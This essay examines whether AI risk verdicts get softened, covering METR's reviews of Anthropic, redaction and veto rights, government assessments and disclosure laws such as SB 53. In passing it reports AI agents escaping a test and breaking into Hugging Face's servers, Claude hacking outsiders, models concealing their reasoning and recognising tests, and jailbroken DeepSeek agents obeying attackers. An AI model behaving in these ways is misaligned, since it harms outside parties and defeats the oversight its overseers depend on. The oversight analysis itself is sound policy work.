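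Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz summarizes the result as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Similarly, in an earlier review of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted the verdict of "very low but not negligible" but disputed several of the claims behind it.

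METR's agreement means less here than it did in the February review of automated research, when METR could draw on its own tests and months of public use. Jurkovic and colleagues had to accept Anthropic's description of the facts, so they could judge whether the argument was sound but couldn't check the facts themselves.

Anthropic came closest to plainly softening a risk verdict in a letter to Congress, which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. The company wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. This gave lawmakers only the part of the explanation that reflected less badly on the model, since a misconfigured test explains how Claude reached the internet but not what it did there. Anthropic later backed away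 from the claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

### Verdicts that measure different things

AI companies don't all assess the same thing when they report risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (14 August 2026) reported that Anthropic rated its risk of misalignment "low" and that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI was describing what its model might be able to do, while Anthropic was describing how likely harm was with its safeguards in place. The two statements also concerned different dangers, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI had the more dangerous model. A single model could have critical cyber capabilities and still pose a low risk of misalignment, or the reverse.

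Neither statement included a probability. By saying it couldn't rule something out, OpenAI at least showed that it doesn't treat doubt as a clean result. "Low" conveys slightly more about the overall danger, but readers may interpret it differently when they trust the company.

Anthropic's verdicts contain no numbers, although its reports use them elsewhere. It defines the automation threshold as a doubling, and it set numerical marks for its virology tests. In its February report, Anthropic gave an example of how large an effect from sabotage would concern it, a 50% increase in the likelihood of another global catastrophe, but it didn't give the starting likelihood. A 50% increase would turn a 0.1% chance into 0.15%, or a 10% chance into 15%, and these call for very different precautions.

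An outside assessor can make companies easier to compare by asking each the same questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act on their own. xAI did not take part. The study covered only misalignment in internal use, so a developer's result is little evidence of whether its models could help someone build a weapon.

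### What employees think, and what disclosure costs

Employees may judge the danger differently than their companies do in published reports. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

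OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed in its reply that the employees are worried.

"Many" could mean a dozen people or several hundred, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The story also doesn't contradict the August verdict of "low", which covered models up to 15 July and how the company was using them then. It does suggest that readers should not extend that verdict to newer models. In February, Anthropic had treated the opinions of 16 employees as its main evidence that the risk was very low. Ignoring employees' opinions now that some are unwelcome would be inconsistent, although an anonymously sourced news story is no better a sample than the survey was.

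Most of the evidence against Anthropic's verdicts comes from the company's own disclosures. It disclosed the inactive classifiers and the unreleased model, and it gave METR the survey questions. Its August report also described accidental training on misaligned behavior and AI agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz came away with a moderately better opinion of the company because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He added that this holds only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones, which readers can't verify.

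A developer that publishes less gives critics less to examine, so the number of known faults is a poor measure of how careful a company is. Anthropic also benefits from its disclosures, because they support its claim to be the responsible developer. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed stronger biological safeguards and support for regulation among the choices that had hurt the company commercially, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of its size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those choices.

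METR's agreement with the verdicts also depends partly on Anthropic's honesty. After its first review, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the process. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz, it did not do so for the August report.

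## Can outside evaluators publish what they find?

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review of the February risk report. The two had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic kept a veto over publication while they piloted the review process. It did not use the veto, and according to METR, it did not remove anything from the text.

A *redaction right* is narrower, and lets a company remove confidential information from a review but not block the rest. An evaluator has *editorial independence* if it alone decides on its methods, conclusions and wording. It can still face redactions, since a company can black out a table of figures without changing the conclusion drawn from it. Readers therefore can't assume that they will see an independent evaluator's evidence.

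### What an evaluator depends on

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer. To assess an unreleased model, or the way a company monitors it, an evaluator needs the company's permission. In early 2026, the four companies METR studied each voluntarily gave it access to their strongest internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models.

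The company usually chooses its evaluator as well, and sometimes pays it. METR runs on donations. It has accepted no money from AI companies and can't take gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it relies on large amounts of free model use from developers. Other evaluators have closer financial ties. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged in the same announcement that this was not how it should work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.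 One contract is unlikely to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but the team doing the work may still want another contract.

Evaluators may also have supporters who expect bad news. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often rank AI catastrophe among the greatest dangers. METR's donors include funds with roots in that movement, such as Longview Philanthropy. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's verdicts, though it could have rejected them to please any donors who wanted alarming findings. This is some evidence against a bias towards alarm, although agreeing also helps METR keep its access.

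### From a veto to a redaction right

METR did its early work for developers under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to reveal its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. By the time it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it could publish a report, but with cuts. Sato, a METR employee, later told a reader that the cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

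Even an unused veto makes a body of reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether any were blocked. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of them damning, and companies block half of the damning ones. Readers will see 10 damning reviews out of 90, or 11%, and will think serious faults are about half as common as they are. In the spring of 2026, METR could at least say publicly that it was reviewing Anthropic's report. This gave Anthropic a reason not to block the review, since people would have noticed that it never appeared and suspected the worst.

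The four companies in METR's early 2026 study had no right to approve the public report. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. A company that expected a bad result could have used this to keep the findings about itself from being published.

METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected this study. It objected to relatively few redactions, and it told readers about a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary care, but it tilts the report in the companies' favor if flattering claims with equally thin support stay in.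 Outsiders can't tell whether any did.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies. Outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, listing their conditions for accepting, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

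In private, both companies were asking for more control than these promises implied. Reuters reported on 13 October that until at least 5 October both had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. According to Stan's summary of the companies' replies, OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and sign off on reports from new firms while they learn how its models work.

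A right to sign off a report is a veto, and here it applies to the evaluators least able to resist one. Anthropic's description of its established partners is also hard to reconcile with METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, which Anthropic could still have vetoed when METR published it on 20 October, about a month after Amodei's promise. METR and Anthropic may have agreed on those terms before September.

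Under the approach METR set out on 14 October, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may tell readers whether the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The next day Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

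| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Early evaluations | Keep the findings secret | Nothing without permission |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Veto or redact | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted it |
| Study of four companies, early 2026 | Redact, or leave silently | Which redactions it considered highly relevant |
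| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is a good test of the newer terms. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. If METR had been unable to mention the redactions, readers would have mistaken the published benchmark scores for its main evidence.

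Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because no other outsider can see the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw it might have estimated quite a different speed-up.

### Trade secrets

AI companies fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could take valuable information to competitors. Anthropic also says that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. Even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept this argument. If a description of how Anthropic had sped up its research helped competitors do the same, publishing it would add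 to the danger METR was trying to measure.

Evaluators can leak information unintentionally. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026 in *Novedades*, a list of its news. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality to assure companies that it can keep their secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But good security doesn't settle what an evaluator may publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the pace of Anthropic's research interests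 competitors for much the same reason that it worries the public. A company can therefore redact in good faith and still remove the most alarming evidence.

Reviewers can judge whether a redaction is justified if they have seen the redacted text. For a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR commented on whether these decisions were appropriate. Nobody does the same when Anthropic redacts METR's text. A third party that both sides accept could do so, and could often release a number without revealing the method behind it. A competitor can't copy a research technique just from knowing that it doubled someone's speed.

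According to Reuters, negotiators have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Both measures would make leaks less likely, but staff would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague assigned to watch. The ban would also make it harder to compare companies, which METR could do in early 2026 because it had access to four. Companies may not need this much protection. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which says that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent.

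### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

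OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

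The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and dismissed employees have an incentive to say they lost their jobs over a principle. OpenAI also did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings. On 22 October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about them had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may decide to say as little as possible, and METR would never find out what information it had missed.

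### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether auditors' incentives change what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

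The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at randomly selected plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

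Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% did. Auditors passed 93% of the plants although only 41% complied, so at most 44% of the passes were correct (41 ÷ 93). Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Across all the pollutants checked, auditors under the old rules falsely reported a reading as compliant in 29% of cases. Under the new rules, this fell to roughly 6%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut it most. Their managers presumably expected the regulator to act once it had accurate readings.

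The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. It also concerns quantities that a second person can measure. An auditor who records a false particulate reading knows it is false, but an evaluator who accepts a risk rating of "low" may believe it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are closer to AI risk verdicts, because a rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to fail to repay. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, first Moody's and then, in 1974, Standard & Poor's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than those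 of Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, because it raised its ratings where it had most to gain, on bonds that offered larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

The agencies later gave their highest grade, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities backed by American home loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Fees were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Many investors made the same mistake while risking their own money. The comparison of corporate bonds is therefore better evidence about the effect of payment, even though it involved far less money.

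Competition between credit rating agencies did not solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. An issuer that can choose among agencies can hire the most generous one. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026. Four evaluators may find more than one would, if each can publish. But if OpenAI decides who gets the next assignment, each also has a reason to be less critical than the other three.

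### What could work for AI

Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable evaluators, but few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. METR lists about two dozen technical staff. Its November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that calls METR and similar organizations "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. METR has since announced that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so skilled people may now be harder to find than money. Evaluators also specialize, so SecureBio, which works on biological risks, could not simply swap places with METR.

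Companies could more easily adopt central payment. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their AI spending, and an independent body could hire the evaluators and renew their contracts. This would remove the incentive that spoiled the Gujarat audits without requiring a large pool of evaluators. METR already refuses the companies' money, but it still needs their permission for each new assessment, and a fund would not change that.

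A second evaluator could back-check some parts of an assessment by rerunning a random tenth of the virology or hacking tests and publishing any differences. An assessor who didn't know which tests would be chosen would have to be careful with all of them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator can't rerun a judgment such as "low", but could write an independent one from the same evidence before seeing the first. Comparing the two would show readers how much the judgment depends on who makes it.

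Unlike Gujarat's plants, which could not decline to be audited, an AI company that dislikes a strict evaluator can refuse access or leave a study halfway. The companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Evaluators who insist on terms that let them publish more may therefore get to study fewer companies. As long as access is voluntary, METR faces this tradeoff each time it negotiates.

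## Do government AI assessments and disclosure laws resist softening?

METR can assess a company's unreleased models only as long as the company gives it access. A government can commission its own assessment, whose authors don't need a developer's approval to publish, and can make it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about danger. But governments also have policies to defend and industries to promote, which may soften their assessments, and companies may respond to a law against misleading statements by making their statements too vague to be misleading.

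### Two international reports with one chair

The countries that met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science now in its second full edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to that edition and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel of nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback.

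The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appointed the writers and had the final say on the text. If a member of the advisory panel still objected to the near-final draft, the report could note the objection in a footnote or an appendix. A determined government can get a sentence deleted from the IPCC's summary, but under these rules it could only have its objection noted.

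The drawback of this arrangement is that the report depends heavily on one person's judgment. Bengio has warned of catastrophe for years, so if his views bias the report, they probably bias it towards alarm. The report also uses wording that readers have to interpret for themselves and can't turn into probabilities. The 2026 edition found that the evidence for several risks had "grown substantially" and that methods of managing them were "improving but insufficient".

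The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The refusal took away some of the report's authority in the country where most leading developers are based, but it didn't change the text. There is no public evidence that any government got a finding weakened in either edition.

The United Nations set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from over 2,600 applicants, the General Assembly appointed them, and the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The Assembly's vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s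 mandate and competence".

Governments had argued about how much influence to keep over the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that his side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

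Governments limited the scope of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI before it had written anything. The founding resolution restricts the panel to non-military matters, so its first report (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and any military use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, which are dangers that governments themselves would create. The report discloses this, but a minister who reads it as a survey of all the dangers will underestimate them.

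Within its scope, the panel is open about what it doesn't know, listing seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. On one of these, terrorism with engineered diseases, it finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". The panel is less open about disagreement among its members. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point, but readers don't learn who disagreed or about what. By contrast, the American assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 election made its minority view public.

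Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at a Swedish university, criticized this smoothing in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* and asked the panel to adopt calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty. They also noted that the panel warns against developers' assessments of their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers. The panel's report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The critics stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September and alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to know whether such ties would lead the panel to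 understate or overstate the risks, since some investors in AI companies are also among the people most worried about AI.

The panel's next publication drew complaints that it overstated the risk, whereas official assessments are usually accused of softening it. The panel released this brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But it also says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

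Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief presented a company's negligence as a machine's misbehavior. They also object that it discusses human extinction while conceding that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". They have a point about negligence, and the panel agrees that OpenAI had overlooked basic security. But agents that exploit careless engineering are dangerous as long as engineers are careless, whoever was to blame in this case. The objection about extinction is stronger, because the panel invites the same alarm as the cancer agency did over processed meat.

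Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The agreement between the two international reports is limited confirmation, because he led both and both reviewed much the same research.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, often on models that developers haven't yet released. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its authors are government employees whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Readers therefore can't infer anything about how biased AI models are from AISI's silence on bias since then.

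The institute has published plenty of bad news about the dangers it still studies. On 2 December 2026 it reported that AI models are becoming harder to oversee, because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, which makes its good behavior in tests less reassuring.

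The institute had forecast this kind of decline in May. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Few assessors report that an earlier forecast was too reassuring, and fewer do so in the abstract, as this paper does. The admission would be even more useful with a figure for how much faster.

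The same finding is slightly milder in the version written for a wider audience, which is the one most people will read. The technical abstract describes "many" properties as weakening, while the introduction to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes "several". The change is very small and may have been unintentional, but it goes in the usual direction.

The institute has also reported its own failures. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. It paused its riskiest tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, explains what it changed before resuming most of them. Apart from that one adjective, nothing public suggests that ministers or developers have softened the institute's findings. Outsiders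 can't rule out softening, because the institute decides which evaluations to publish and developers can stop giving it access.

### The American center and DeepSeek

The American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce, which renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The second duty makes CAISI partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

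In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, including how much they repeat the Communist Party's talking points. CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of September. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

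CAISI's measurements were probably about right. Critics, including developers of openly available models, saw the evaluation as an argument for American exports presented as a safety test, and complained that it compared a model anyone can download with commercial services that have extra protection. But one of the American models, gpt-oss, was also free to download, which weakens that objection. Researchers at Cisco had found months earlier that an older DeepSeek model resisted almost no attacks.

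If there was bias, it came from the choice of question and the minister's interpretation of the answer. As with Team B, nobody had to alter a result. The finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to misuse than American ones is about safeguards, and it doesn't show that every business using DeepSeek is in danger. One test for bias would be whether CAISI publishes equally unflattering numbers about American models in the same format.

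There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding about an American model, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which has a large stake in its findings. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues recount that a Commerce export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026, and that officials reversed the order after 18 days. A risk assessment written in that department could help justify either the order or its reversal.

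### What the disclosure laws forbid

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these internal-use summaries. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* points out that outsiders can't tell who inside a company is responsible for this work.

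The law forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Assessors who have convinced themselves of a comforting conclusion are acting in good faith, as in much of the softening described so far, but the developer can still be liable if the conclusion was unreasonable.

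A case over Anthropic's August statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research, for example, might be hard to prove. A prosecutor could point to the doubts the company had reportedly kept private, and Anthropic could answer that a reasonable person may state what they think is probable. A risk rating of "low" would be even harder to challenge, because the word has no fixed meaning, unless an email or a draft showed that the people who wrote it believed something else.

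SB 53 makes such evidence easier to find. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could then compare the published and unredacted versions, as the Senate did with the CIA's two accounts of Iraq's weapons.

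New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, also penalizes false statements. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers for incomplete answers to a formal request, as well as for incorrect or misleading ones. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily use the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin they allowed, and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, but they may state the risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

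| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the assessment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public (summary for each model) and the state emergency office (internal use) | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
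| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If delaying a launch by a week would cost it more than $1 million, California's $1 million penalty alone won't persuade it to publish an alarming assessment. Europe could fine the same company up to $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. In California, bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more than the fine, though only the state's attorney general can sue.

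The laws are too new to have much of a record, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on when reassuring wording becomes misleading. In the best-known accusation, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If ambiguity is an adequate defense, companies have an incentive to write ambiguous frameworks.

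Courts could also strike down SB 53. An order by President Trump created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and extremism. American courts are more willing to let a state require companies to disclose plain facts than contested opinions. A requirement to publish test scores is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement to publish what readers most need, a judgment about how dangerous a model is.

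### Who may an employee tell?

Prosecutors will rarely discover softening unless an insider tells them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An analyst whose manager changed "significant help" to "limited help" could report the published sentence as a misleading statement. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors how it is being used.

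SB 53's whistleblower rules don't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over conversations with METR, and the rules wouldn't obviously cover those conversations even if he had been warning of a danger. They also don't cover an engineer outside the safety team who happens to find a problem, although other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

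### Risk statements in a stock-market filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the main risks to its business. If the filing gets an important fact wrong, or misleads by leaving one out, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defense.

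Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100, and the price falls to $70 after investors learn of a danger that its filing concealed. The buyers could claim up to $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The company could reduce that amount by proving that some or all of the fall had other causes.

Three American court decisions bear closely on AI risk. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is important enough to disclose depends on its probability multiplied by its magnitude. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, so a company can't leave out a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. In *Omnicare* (2015), the court ruled that an honest opinion isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut its basis. "We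 believe the risk is low" could fail this test if half the safety team had disagreed in writing. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company over a warning that security problems could arise, which they alleged was misleading because the company already knew of one.

These rules push companies to warn too much, since investors seldom sue over a danger that never arrived. They also protect investors rather than the public. An epidemic that killed thousands of people would matter under them only to the extent that it lowered the value of the shares. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, the shareholders' claims would be worth little. The UN panel's brief raises the similar problem of losses "too large for a single firm to cover".

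Even so, a stock-market filing, like the one in which Anthropic announced that it had met its automation threshold, lets outsiders compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells the public. If a developer tells the public that its risk is "very low" and tells investors that its models could cause catastrophic harm, the two statements may be consistent, since the first is about likelihood and the second about possibility, but the developer's lawyers will have to make sure that they are.

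### Vaguer or truer?

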